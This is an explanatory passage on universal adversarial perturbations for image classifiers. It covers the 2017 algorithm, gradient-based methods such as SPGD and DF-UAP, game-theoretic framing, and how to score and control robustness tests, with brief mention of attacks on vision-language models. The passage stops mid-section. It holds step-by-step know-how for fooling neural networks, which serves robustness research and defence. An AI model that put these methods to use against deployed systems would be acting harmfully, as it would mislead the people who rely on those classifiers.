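# Universal adversarial perturbations and game-theoretic methods for finding them

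## What a universal perturbation is

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed change that makes a neural network give a wrong answer on most of the inputs it is added to. In the best-studied case, the network is an image classifier, a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, and the perturbation is a faint swirling pattern the same size as the photograph. Because the pattern does not depend on the photograph, an attacker can compute it once and then add it, pixel by pixel, to any photograph.

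The name comes from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), a paper presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2017. A few years earlier, Christian Szegedy and others had shown that a change too small to see could flip a classifier's answer, but they computed a separate change for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether a single change could work for all pictures. For each of six networks that sort photographs into the thousand ImageNet categories, they found a pattern that changed the label on most of 50,000 photographs, none of which had been used to compute it. In one case, a network labeled a camel as a three-toed sloth, though a person looking at the altered picture would still have seen an ordinary camel.

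### Classifiers, gradients and norms

To a program, a photograph is a list of numbers, x. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255), or 150,528 in all. A neural network classifier is a function k that assigns x a label k(x). It computes a score for every label and picks the one with the highest score. The images for which two labels, such as "camel" and "sloth", tie for the top score form the decision boundary between those labels. An adversarial perturbation is a change to x that moves it across such a boundary but is too small for a human viewer to notice.

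Training a network means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), where x is the input and y is the correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss.

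To do that, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. This is another list of 150,528 numbers, one for each number in the picture, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding number increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients for training, can also compute this one, so anyone who has the weights can get it with little computation. Attacks that rely on such access are called white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients.

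The literature mostly uses two measures of how small a perturbation is. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of its largest entry. An ℓ∞ budget of 10 means that no number in the picture may change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used that budget in some runs and an ℓ2 budget of 2,000 in others. The average picture in their test set had an ℓ∞ norm of about 250 and an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000, so each budget was roughly 4% of the average picture's norm. The two budgets still aren't interchangeable, because a pattern that shifts each of a picture's 150,528 numbers by exactly 10 has an ℓ2 norm of about 3,880, nearly twice the ℓ2 budget.

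The perturbations within a budget ε form a norm ball of radius ε. Attack algorithms often step outside this ball, so they project the perturbation back by replacing it with the nearest one inside the ball. The ℓ∞ projection clips every entry to between −ε and ε. The ℓ2 projection shrinks the whole vector to length ε without changing its direction. For the vector (3, −4) and a budget of 2, the ℓ∞ projection is (2, −2) and the ℓ2 projection is (1.2, −1.6).

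### The definition

Let μ be the distribution from which the pictures come, for example natural photographs. A vector v is a universal perturbation for the classifier k, with budget ε and tolerance δ, if it meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

Here p names the norm, usually 2 or ∞. With δ = 0.2, v has to change the label on at least 80% of pictures. (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote ξ for the budget; most later work writes ε.)

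Without the budget, the definition would be trivial, because a large enough v would drown out every picture. The second condition compares the new label with the network's original label, not the true one, so a photograph that the network had wrong from the start still counts if its label changes to any other. The definition doesn't require v to be the smallest such vector or the only one. The Lausanne and Lyon team got clearly different patterns for the same network just by shuffling the order of the pictures in their computation.

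What separates this from a per-input perturbation is who moves first. A per-input attacker sees x and then picks a change r to suit it. A universal attacker has to settle on v before any x arrives. In terms of the loss, the two attackers are after different quantities:

- per-input: E[ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + r, y) ]
- universal: max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of E[ L(θ, x + v, y) ]

E is the average over the data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed training networks to make the per-input quantity small. This quantity is never lower than the universal one, because an attacker who chooses a perturbation separately for each picture can choose v every time. So a network that resists every per-input perturbation of size ε also resists every universal one of that size. But a network that resists universal perturbations may still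 be vulnerable to per-input ones, so resistance to universal perturbations does not establish robustness in general.

A universal perturbation has a weaker effect than a per-input one, but applying it to a new image takes less computation. A per-input attack needs a new optimisation for each image, with access to the network. Once the universal attacker has found v, they only need to add it to each image. In their survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) give this as the reason universal perturbations are more practical to deploy.

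The word "universal" refers to the range of pictures a perturbation works on. Whether it also works on networks other than the one it was computed for is a separate question, called transfer. Some authors don't separate the two. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), for example, contrasts input-specific perturbations with universal ones that mislead "multiple inputs and models". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a good deal of transfer and called their patterns doubly universal because of it, but the definition above involves only one network.

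### Three attacks on single pictures

Most methods for computing a universal perturbation borrow their steps from attacks on single pictures. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It consists of one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) )

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every number in the picture moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the picture, no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget could raise it further. The increase would be ε·m·n, where n is the number of entries and m the average size of a gradient entry. Invisible changes can therefore do a lot of damage, because many tiny contributions add up. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from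 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the step produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% in a stronger network. Real losses are not linear, so a single step can miss points that a search that takes several smaller steps would find.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the patient version. The attacker starts from a random point in the norm ball around x, takes a signed gradient step of some small size α, projects the result back into the ball, computes the gradient afresh at the new point, and goes on in this way:

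xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Π is the projection. Despite its name, PGD raises the loss, because "descent" refers to the negative of the loss. The loss has many separate peaks, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the starting point. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The team conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find a perturbation with a much higher loss than PGD finds. The experiment is good evidence for this but doesn't prove it, and they allowed that there might be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely reach.

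DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), has no fixed budget. It looks for the shortest path, in ℓ2 length, from a picture to the nearest decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, where the label is the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest path is exactly r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖², which is perpendicular to the boundary and has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. The boundaries of a deep network curve, so the algorithm replaces each score with its linear approximation at the current point and calculates the distance to each resulting boundary between the current label and another. It then steps to the closest one and repeats until the label changes. Because the path tends to stop on the boundary itself, the algorithm finally lengthens the total perturbation by 2%. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the average perturbation was 0.19% of the picture's length, against 4.7% for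 FGSM with the smallest ε that fooled 90% of pictures. The comparison slightly favours DeepFool, which minimises ℓ2 length, while FGSM works to an ℓ∞ limit. DeepFool's search is greedy and not guaranteed to find the true minimum, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on how far a picture lies from the boundary. The 2017 algorithm for universal perturbations uses DeepFool as its inner step.

### Who noticed it first

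Commenters on a blog review of *Universal adversarial perturbations* disagreed about how new the idea was. One reported that Ian Goodfellow had described the work on Twitter as mostly a rehash of his own ideas from 2015, the year the FGSM paper appeared at a conference. Another replied that the only evidence for this was one ambiguous sentence in the conclusion of one of Goodfellow's papers. Readers can check that sentence for themselves, but the report of the tweet is hearsay.

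Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in their paper's closing summary that, because direction matters most, "adversarial perturbations generalize across different clean examples". A clean example is an input that nobody has tampered with, so on a plain reading this is the idea of a universal perturbation, about two years before the paper that introduced the term. They did not test the idea by computing one vector, adding it unchanged to many pictures and counting the errors. Their longer discussion of how adversarial examples generalise concerns transfer between networks. They also followed a single direction away from a single picture and found errors along a long unbroken stretch. This shows that the exact endpoint matters little for that picture, but not whether the same direction would cause errors on others.

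"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" comes closest to a universal perturbation with its attack on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The most damaging perturbation for any image is ε times the sign of the classifier's weights, added for one digit and subtracted for the other. This raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Adding the same vector to every image would push one digit across the decision boundary and move the other further from it. The attack therefore relies on a universal direction, along which each input is shifted by its own amount and sign, and not on a universal perturbation in the strict sense.

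To compare with their own method, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether a perturbation computed for one picture also works on others. They computed one for a randomly picked picture, with DeepFool and again with FGSM, scaled it to an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 and added it to the rest of the test set. At that size, their own pattern, computed from many pictures, fooled the network CaffeNet on 85% of pictures, while a random vector fooled it on 10%. None of the alternatives they tried got beyond 45%, according to the conference poster by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017).

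On this evidence, Goodfellow has a fair claim to the qualitative remark but not much more. The later paper defined universal perturbations, gave a method for finding them and showed that a faint one is enough for most photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team could have given Goodfellow more credit, since they cited the earlier work for the one-step attack but did not mention the sentence about clean examples. Other researchers have generally credited the later team. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, described the existence of universal perturbations as "recently shown", and Chaubey and colleagues credit Moosavi-Dezfooli's team with introducing them.

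### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

The discussion so far assumes a fixed network, but its owner can retrain it once a pattern becomes known, the attacker can then compute a new pattern, and so on. Game theory models this kind of contest as a game, which consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number per combination specifies both payoffs.

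Matching pennies is a stock example, used in the university lecture slides *From Optimality to Equilibrium*. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal it. If the coins match, Even wins Odd's penny; if they differ, Odd wins Even's. The table gives Even's payoff.

| | Odd plays heads | Odd plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even plays heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Even plays tails** | −1 | +1 |

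A best response is the action that does best against a given choice by the opponent. If the opponent plays heads, Even's best response is heads and Odd's is tails. A pure strategy is a single fixed action. No pair of pure strategies is stable in this game, because the losing player would have won by showing the other side of the coin. A player who had to reveal their choice first would therefore lose every time.

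The solution is a mixed strategy, a random draw from the available actions with chosen probabilities. Suppose Odd plays heads with probability q. Then Even's expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Even should always play heads if q is above ½ and always play tails if q is below ½, so Even can exploit Odd's strategy unless q = ½. The same reasoning applies to Even's probabilities. When both players choose heads with probability ½, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and a pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. As the lecture notes *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium* put it, "no rational player should be consistently outwitted", and here each player can guarantee an expected payoff of zero.

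The equal odds come from the symmetric payoffs. Suppose two heads win Even 7 pennies from Odd instead of 1, and the other payoffs stay the same. Even now expects 8q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, which are equal at q = 0.2. Odd therefore shows heads only one time in five, which makes two heads less likely. Even also plays heads one time in five, and wins 0.6 of a penny per round on average. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

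Matching pennies can also be played with an attacker in Even's place, who picks one of two patterns, and a player called the classifier in Odd's place, who picks one of two networks. Each pattern fools exactly one network, and the two patterns fool different networks. If the classifier always picks the same network, the attacker can always use the pattern that fools it, but if the classifier picks either network with equal probability, each pattern fails half the time. In practice the attacker chooses among all vectors in a norm ball and the classifier among all settings of the weights, so the table has infinitely many rows and columns.

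## Setting up a test and choosing the score

The definition of a universal perturbation leaves the tester to choose the norm, the budget, what counts as an error, what the attacker knows about the network, and where the images come from. Some of these choices can change the final percentage by tens of points, so it is best to fix them before computing anything. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for people who test defences, similarly calls for a threat model, a precise statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

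### Norm and budget

On ImageNet the usual budget is an ℓ∞ norm of 10 grey levels out of 255, often written 10/255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose it, along with an ℓ2 budget of 2,000, to keep the pattern nearly invisible. The exact number is arbitrary, and the main reason to use it today is that so many later papers do. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) calls it the conventional setting. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) used 8 on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and up to 76.5 on MNIST, where a black-and-white digit stays legible under a large change.

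The choice of norm can also change which network looks more robust. In the 2017 results, the perturbation changed fewer of VGG-16's labels than CaffeNet's under the ℓ∞ budget (78.3% against 93.3%), but more under the ℓ2 budget (90.3% against 85.6%). A tester with no reason to prefer one norm should test with both.

Universal tests use larger budgets than most per-input tests because one perturbation has to work on thousands of images instead of being fitted to a single image's gradient. Shafahi and colleagues put the usual ImageNet budget for universal perturbations at 10, and note that 2 is often enough for a per-input attack to do considerable damage. Defences against per-input attacks on ImageNet have therefore concentrated on small budgets, and a network that resists per-input changes of size 2 may still fail against a universal one of size 10. Transfer tests, which compute perturbations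 on one network and try them on others, can use large budgets even for per-input perturbations. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) allows 16.

A budget is only a rough guide to visibility, because it limits how far each pixel can move, but a shift of 10 levels that disappears in grass may show up in a clear sky. Lee and colleagues report visible artefacts on pictures with large plain regions and regard this as a common problem for universal methods, since one pattern has to work on every picture. *LAMP* (2026), an attack on models that read several images together with text, uses a budget of 12/255 because larger budgets added little success and made the change easier to see. Checking whether a perturbation is invisible therefore requires looking at the perturbed pictures, including plain ones.

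The budget has a large effect on the score. Lee and colleagues' perturbation for the network ResNet-50 changed the label on 66% of pictures at a budget of 8, 78% at 10 and 95% at 16. At 10, their method beat an older one, TRM-UAP, by about 4 points, so raising the budget from 10 to 16 changed the score roughly four times as much as switching methods did. At 16, the two methods scored almost the same.

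For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting success against budget and checking that it always rises. The check can catch a failed search. In Lee and colleagues' results for MobileNet, TRM-UAP scores 79.7% at a budget of 8 but 73.1% at 10. Any perturbation allowed at 8 is also allowed at 10, so the drop must come from the search, not the network.

### The attacker's goal and knowledge

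An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose. The untargeted test suits someone who wants to know how easily a network breaks. The targeted test is closer to the concerns of someone like the owner of a face recognition system, where an intruder wants to pass as a specific employee. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, test their defence against targeted attacks, with eight randomly chosen target labels per network. Before the defence, their perturbations sent 71.4% of ImageNet pictures to the target label on a ResNet-50, and the network still labelled 13.4% correctly. The remaining 15% or so got other wrong labels, and an untargeted test would have counted those as successes too.

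A targeted score should leave out pictures that already belong to the target class, as Sun and colleagues do. This hardly matters on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, but on CIFAR-10 one picture in ten belongs to the target class. If those pictures counted, a perturbation that did nothing would score about 9% on a network with 93% accuracy.

An "attack success rate" can measure how often a perturbation disrupts a system's output or how often it produces the output the attacker wanted, and the two rates can be very different. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) attacked four vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in free text, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers with and without the perturbation. The perturbation disturbed 66.4% of the answers, but only 0.756% contained any trace of the content the attacker wanted.

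A tester who owns the network should start with a white-box attack, since it is normally the strongest. A black-box attack often computes its perturbation on a surrogate, a different network that the attacker can inspect, so it may fail only because the surrogate was a poor match for the target. Black-box tests show what an outsider could do, and the outsider may know very little. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, the attacker has no access to the target models, their datasets or their tasks while building the perturbation.

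Researchers should report each score with both the network used to compute the perturbation and the network tested. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed one perturbation on UNI2-h, a network that analyses tissue images, and cut that network's accuracy to 12.27%. The same perturbation cut accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% on Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% on Prov-GigaPath.

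### Building images and held-out images

A perturbation may exploit quirks of the pictures used to build it, so it has to be scored on other pictures. The standard ImageNet split, which dates from 2017, uses 10,000 training photographs, ten per category, to build the perturbation and the 50,000 validation photographs to score it. With that many building images, the scores on the two sets differ little. The largest gap Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found was for VGG-19 under the ℓ2 budget, where the perturbation changed 86.9% of labels on the building images and 84.5% on new ones. Fewer building images usually mean a weaker perturbation, so a report of the test should state how many were used.

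Many methods also have settings to tune, such as the step size, and tuning them on the held-out pictures would make the result look better than it is. Lee and colleagues chose theirs on 1,000 training images. A more demanding test uses held-out pictures from another source. When Wang and colleagues tried their pattern on tissue images from a separate collection, accuracy still fell by about 20%.

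### Fooling ratio and accuracy under attack

Suppose a tester has 1,000 images and the network labels 760 of them correctly. With the perturbation added, the network gets 620 of those 760 wrong. Of the 240 images it originally mislabeled, 200 receive a new label, and 20 of the new labels are correct.

| With the perturbation | Correct at first | Wrong at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | 140 | 40 | 180 |
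| New label, wrong | 620 | 180 | 800 |
| New label, correct | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The fooling ratio is the share of images whose label changes, which here is (620 + 200) / 1,000 = 82%. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network labels correctly after the perturbation is added, here (140 + 20) / 1,000 = 16%. The success rate on initially correct images is 620 / 760 = 81.6%. Some papers, including the pathology study, give the drop in accuracy, which here is 60 percentage points.

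Shafahi and colleagues object to the fooling ratio because it rises when a perturbation corrects a mistake, as happens for 20 images here. It also counts the 180 images that went from one wrong label to another, which may not matter to anyone using the network. Its advantages are that it is zero when there is no perturbation and that it doesn't require correct labels, so a tester can compute it on any set of photographs.

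Accuracy under attack is closer to what the network's owner cares about, but it also counts mistakes the network would have made without the attack. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended networks, uses attack success rate instead for this reason. Measuring success only on images the network initially got right solves this problem, but each network is then tested on a different set of images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this by scoring on 500 images that every system in the comparison got right before the attack, though these are probably easier than average.

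The published percentages alone are not enough to convert one score into another. If accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 76% to 16%, the fooling ratio could be as low as 60% (600 correct labels lost and no other labels changed) or, in principle, as high as 100% (all 760 correct labels lost, 160 mistakes corrected, and the other 80 mistakes replaced by new ones). Shafahi and colleagues had to run the 2017 code again to compare accuracies, because the original paper gave only fooling ratios. The best practice is to publish the four-way count, or at least the fooling ratio and the accuracy before and after.

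### Controls

The first control is random noise of the same norm, which shows how much of the damage comes from the size of the perturbation alone. On CaffeNet, with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, random noise changed about 10% of labels and the universal perturbation changed 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image.

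Under an ℓ∞ budget, it is easy to make the random-noise control too weak. Perturbations tend to have many entries at the limit, as the pathology team's histogram shows, while noise drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 has only about 58% of the ℓ2 norm of a pattern whose entries are all −10 or 10. Shuffling the perturbation's own entries gives noise that matches it in both norms.

The next control is a perturbation computed for one image and added to all the others. If it does nearly as well as the universal perturbation, searching over many images has achieved little. In the 2017 comparison, with all perturbations scaled to the same norm, the universal perturbation did far better than this control, the sum of many per-input perturbations, and the average ImageNet picture.

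Repeating the computation with several random seeds shows how much of a result is luck. Lee and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of five runs, and the deviations are mostly under 2 points but reach 2.55. Differences smaller than these deviations deserve little weight. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.90% for its new method on ResNet-152 and 92.86% for the closest rival. Even with 50,000 test images, the sampling error of each figure is about 0.1 points, which is larger than the gap between them.

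Finally, the perturbed pictures should be ones that an image file can store. A pixel at 250 plus a change of 10 makes 260, which is too high for an ordinary image file, so the tester should clip it to 255. Files also store whole numbers, so a change of 0.4 rounds to zero. Networks accept decimals and out-of-range values, so a test that skips these steps can credit the attacker with changes that would be lost in a file. The simplest safeguard is to save the pictures, load them again and score the loaded copies. The format should be lossless, because compression also alters the perturbation. JPEG compression cut the fooling ratio of Lee and colleagues' pattern on ResNet-152 from 85.65% to 58.61%.

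### Comparing published figures

Recent papers agree on less than their similar vocabulary suggests.

| | Limit on size | Building images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ℓ∞ of 10 | 10,000 or 500 | Fooling ratio |
| Lee and colleagues | ℓ∞ of 10 | None | Fooling ratio, five runs |
| Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) | Penalty on the norm | Batches of 64 | Accuracy before and after |

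The first two works use the same budget, score and validation set, so their figures are roughly comparable. The third, *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, penalises perturbations above a target norm but does not forbid them, and it measures the norm after the usual rescaling of pixel values. Its final norm of about 40 corresponds to roughly 2,300 in grey levels, a little above the 2017 ℓ2 budget. The perturbation cut GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%, but for the reasons above, we cannot calculate a fooling ratio from these figures.

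The same score name can refer to different measurements. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, "fooling rate" means the share of adversarial examples that deceive the target network, and each example has its own perturbation. The ranking of methods can also depend on whether an average includes the network used to build the perturbation. For perturbations built on GoogLeNet, TRM-UAP beats Lee and colleagues' method by 72.8% to 72.4% on average over five networks including GoogLeNet, but loses by 69.6% to 70.1% over the other four.

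Fooling ratios from different papers may not be comparable even when the written protocols match. Zhang and colleagues give two white-box fooling ratios for the 2017 method on GoogLeNet, both with a budget of 10 and 10,000 images for building the perturbation. The ratio they take from the original paper is 78.9%, and the ratio in their own comparison is 55.0%. Different pretrained weights, image preparation or stopping rules could each contribute to this gap, which is far larger than most of the improvements reported for new methods. A new method's lead is therefore most reliable when one team has run both methods on the same networks and images.

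## Computing a universal perturbation by gradients

The 2017 method builds up a perturbation one image at a time. Most later methods take the gradient of the average loss over a batch of images and adjust v in small steps, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Batch methods are faster, need only a few lines of code and usually find stronger perturbations, but researchers still use the 2017 algorithm as a baseline. Both approaches need white-box access and a set of images from which to build the perturbation.

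### The 2017 algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from v = 0, a set X of building images and a target fooling ratio of 1 − δ. The algorithm passes through X and does the following for each image x:

1. It compares k(x + v) with k(x). If the labels differ, v already works on this image, and the algorithm moves on to the next one.
2. If the labels are the same, DeepFool finds the shortest extra push r that makes k(x + v + r) differ from k(x).
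3. The algorithm adds r to v and projects the sum back into the norm ball of radius ε.

After each pass, the algorithm measures the fooling ratio on X and stops if the ratio has reached the target. DeepFool minimises the ℓ2 length of each push even when the budget is set in ℓ∞, so the projection then clips pushes that were chosen for their ℓ2 length.

One pass may not be enough, because a push for one picture can undo the push for an earlier one. Suppose there are three pictures, each made of two numbers, and the ℓ2 budget is 2. The perturbation v = (a, b) changes picture A's label when a reaches 1, picture B's when b reaches 1, and picture C's when a − b reaches 1. In the first pass, the algorithm adds (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.5, −0.5) for C, so v ends at (1.5, 0.5). Because b is below 1 again, B has its original label back. If the target is to change 60% of the labels, the algorithm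 stops here, with two of the three changed. If the target is 100%, a second pass pushes for B and then for C and ends at (1.75, 0.75), where B again has its original label. Changing all three labels would take an a of at least 2 and a b of at least 1, so v would need a length of at least √5 (about 2.24). That exceeds the budget, so the loop would run forever.

Shafahi and colleagues point out that the outer loop is not guaranteed to converge, so implementations should limit the number of passes. The example also shows why shuffling the images changes the pattern, since each push starts where the last one left v. Five shuffles of X produced five perturbations for GoogLeNet, and no pair had a normalised inner product above 0.1, so the vectors were almost perpendicular.

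The original paper is a better source for implementing the algorithm than *Universal Adversarial Training*, whose pseudo-code reverses the test in the first step and calls DeepFool only if the label has already changed. At v = 0 no label has changed, so the algorithm as written never calls DeepFool and v stays at zero. The mistake didn't affect the experiments in that paper, because Shafahi and colleagues ran the original authors' code.

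With 10,000 building images, the algorithm reached these fooling ratios on the 50,000 validation images:

| Network | ℓ2 budget of 2,000 | ℓ∞ budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from a set X of only 500 images changed the network's labels for more than 30% of validation images, even though at least half of ImageNet's categories had no image in X.

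### Gradient ascent on the average loss

DeepFool's push for one picture takes no account of the other pictures. Shafahi and colleagues instead search directly for the v within the budget that gives the highest average loss over all the building images. Each step uses a mini-batch B, a small random group of images:

1. Add the current v to every image in B and compute the losses.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient of each loss with respect to v, and average these gradients to get g.
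3. Update v to Π( v + α · sign(g) ), where α is the step size and Π is the projection.

This is PGD with one perturbation shared by the whole batch, and later papers call it SPGD. An entry of g is large only if the same change to that entry of the perturbation would raise the loss on many images in the batch. Contributions with opposite signs from different images tend to cancel.

The label y can be the true one or the one the network assigned to the clean image. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, use the network's label. This suits the fooling ratio, and the attacker doesn't need labelled images. In their runs, a batch has 250 images, α is one grey level, and the search makes 20 passes through 10,000 images, for a total of 800 updates of v.

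### Why the loss needs a cap

The cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so a search for the highest average loss can succeed by making the network extremely wrong about very few images. Suppose one perturbation gives three images losses of 30, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 4, 4 and 4. The first fools the network on only one image, because a loss of 0.1 means the network still gives the correct label a probability of about 90%. The second almost certainly fools it on all three, because a loss of 4 means a probability of under 2%. But the search would select the first, because its average loss is 10.07 and the second's is only 4.

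Shafahi and colleagues replace each image's loss with min(L, β), usually with β = 9. In the example, the averages become 3.07 and 4, so the perturbation that works on all three images has the higher average.

The cap also changes the gradient. The capped loss is flat above β, so an image whose loss has passed 9 contributes nothing to g until its loss falls below 9 again. The first step of the 2017 algorithm similarly skips images whose labels have already changed.

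A cap of 9 is sensible for ImageNet because an image then drops out of the gradient only once the network misclassifies it. With a thousand labels, the network's top choice must have a probability of at least 1/1,000, so a correctly classified image has a loss of at most 6.9. With a cap of 2, an image could drop out while its correct label still had a probability of 13%, which might be the highest of any label.

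### Speed and strength against the 2017 algorithm

Shafahi and colleagues ran both methods on the same 5,000 images, with ten passes each and an ℓ∞ budget of 10. The accuracies below are for the validation images.

| | Inception-V1 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a perturbation | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy under the 2017 algorithm | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy under gradient ascent | 19.8% | 22.5% |
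| Time for the 2017 algorithm | 9,856 seconds | 6,076 seconds |
| Time for gradient ascent | 482 seconds | 953 seconds |

Gradient ascent was about 20 times faster than the 2017 algorithm on Inception-V1 and 6 times faster on VGG-16. The 2017 algorithm has to process images one at a time because each update depends on the last, and each update requires a small search. Gradient ascent processes a batch in parallel with one round of backpropagation. It was also the stronger attack on smaller images, reducing accuracy to 13.9% on CIFAR-10 and 5.7% on MNIST, compared with 20.0% and 24.87% for the 2017 algorithm.

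The gap in strength on Inception-V1 probably overstates the new method's advantage. Inception-V1 is another name for GoogLeNet, on which the 2017 paper reported a fooling ratio of 78.9%. In Shafahi's run of the older method, 40.7% of images were still labeled correctly, and most of these had presumably kept the label the network gave them before the perturbation. The fooling ratio was therefore probably not much above 59%. Shafahi's run used fewer images to build the perturbation, which may explain part of the shortfall.

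Other teams have found that capped gradient ascent is stronger than the 2017 algorithm, though the margin varies. On GoogLeNet, with 10,000 images, Liu and colleagues got fooling ratios of 74.5% from the 2017 algorithm and 90.7% from capped gradient ascent. In the 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the figures were 55.0% and 86.1%.

Shafahi and colleagues also point out that stochastic gradient methods have convergence guarantees if the step size shrinks over time. For a deep network, such guarantees ensure at most that the search converges to some perturbation, which may not be the strongest one. The fooling ratio from any of these searches is therefore a lower bound on the ratio that the best perturbation within the budget could achieve.

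### Changing the loss or the gradient estimate

Later refinements keep the mini-batch loop but change the loss or the way the search estimates its gradient.

DF-UAP comes from Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. (This team, at the Korean university KAIST, is not the one behind the 2025 comparison.) Its loss works on logits, the raw scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. If C_y is the logit of the correct label and C_i is the logit of label i, the search minimises

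max( C_y(x + v) − max over i ≠ y of C_i(x + v), −κ )

The difference is the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label. If "camel" scores 12 and the best other label scores 9, the lead is 3, and the perturbation has to bring it below zero. Once the other label leads by κ, the loss is constant and the image stops contributing to the gradient, so κ serves the same purpose as the cap β. The KAIST team argues that cross-entropy gives lower fooling ratios because it involves the logits of all the classes. They update the perturbation with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step for each entry according to recent gradients.

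For a targeted attack, the search instead minimises the lead of the highest-scoring other label over the target t, again with a floor at −κ. In one version, the gradient passes only through the target's logit, so the search raises that logit without directly lowering the others. With "sea lion" as the target, this version changed 93.5% of VGG-16's labels and sent 82.8% of pictures to "sea lion". On AlexNet it changed 90.5% of labels but sent only 49.4% of pictures to the target. Blocking the gradient through the other logits raised the share of pictures sent to the target on two of the five networks and lowered it on three, so its benefit for targeted attacks is doubtful.

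The same group's next method does without labels altogether. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, compare the whole list of logits before and after the perturbation, and minimise their cosine similarity:

cos( k(x), k(x + v) ) = k(x) · k(x + v) / ( ‖k(x)‖ ‖k(x + v)‖ )

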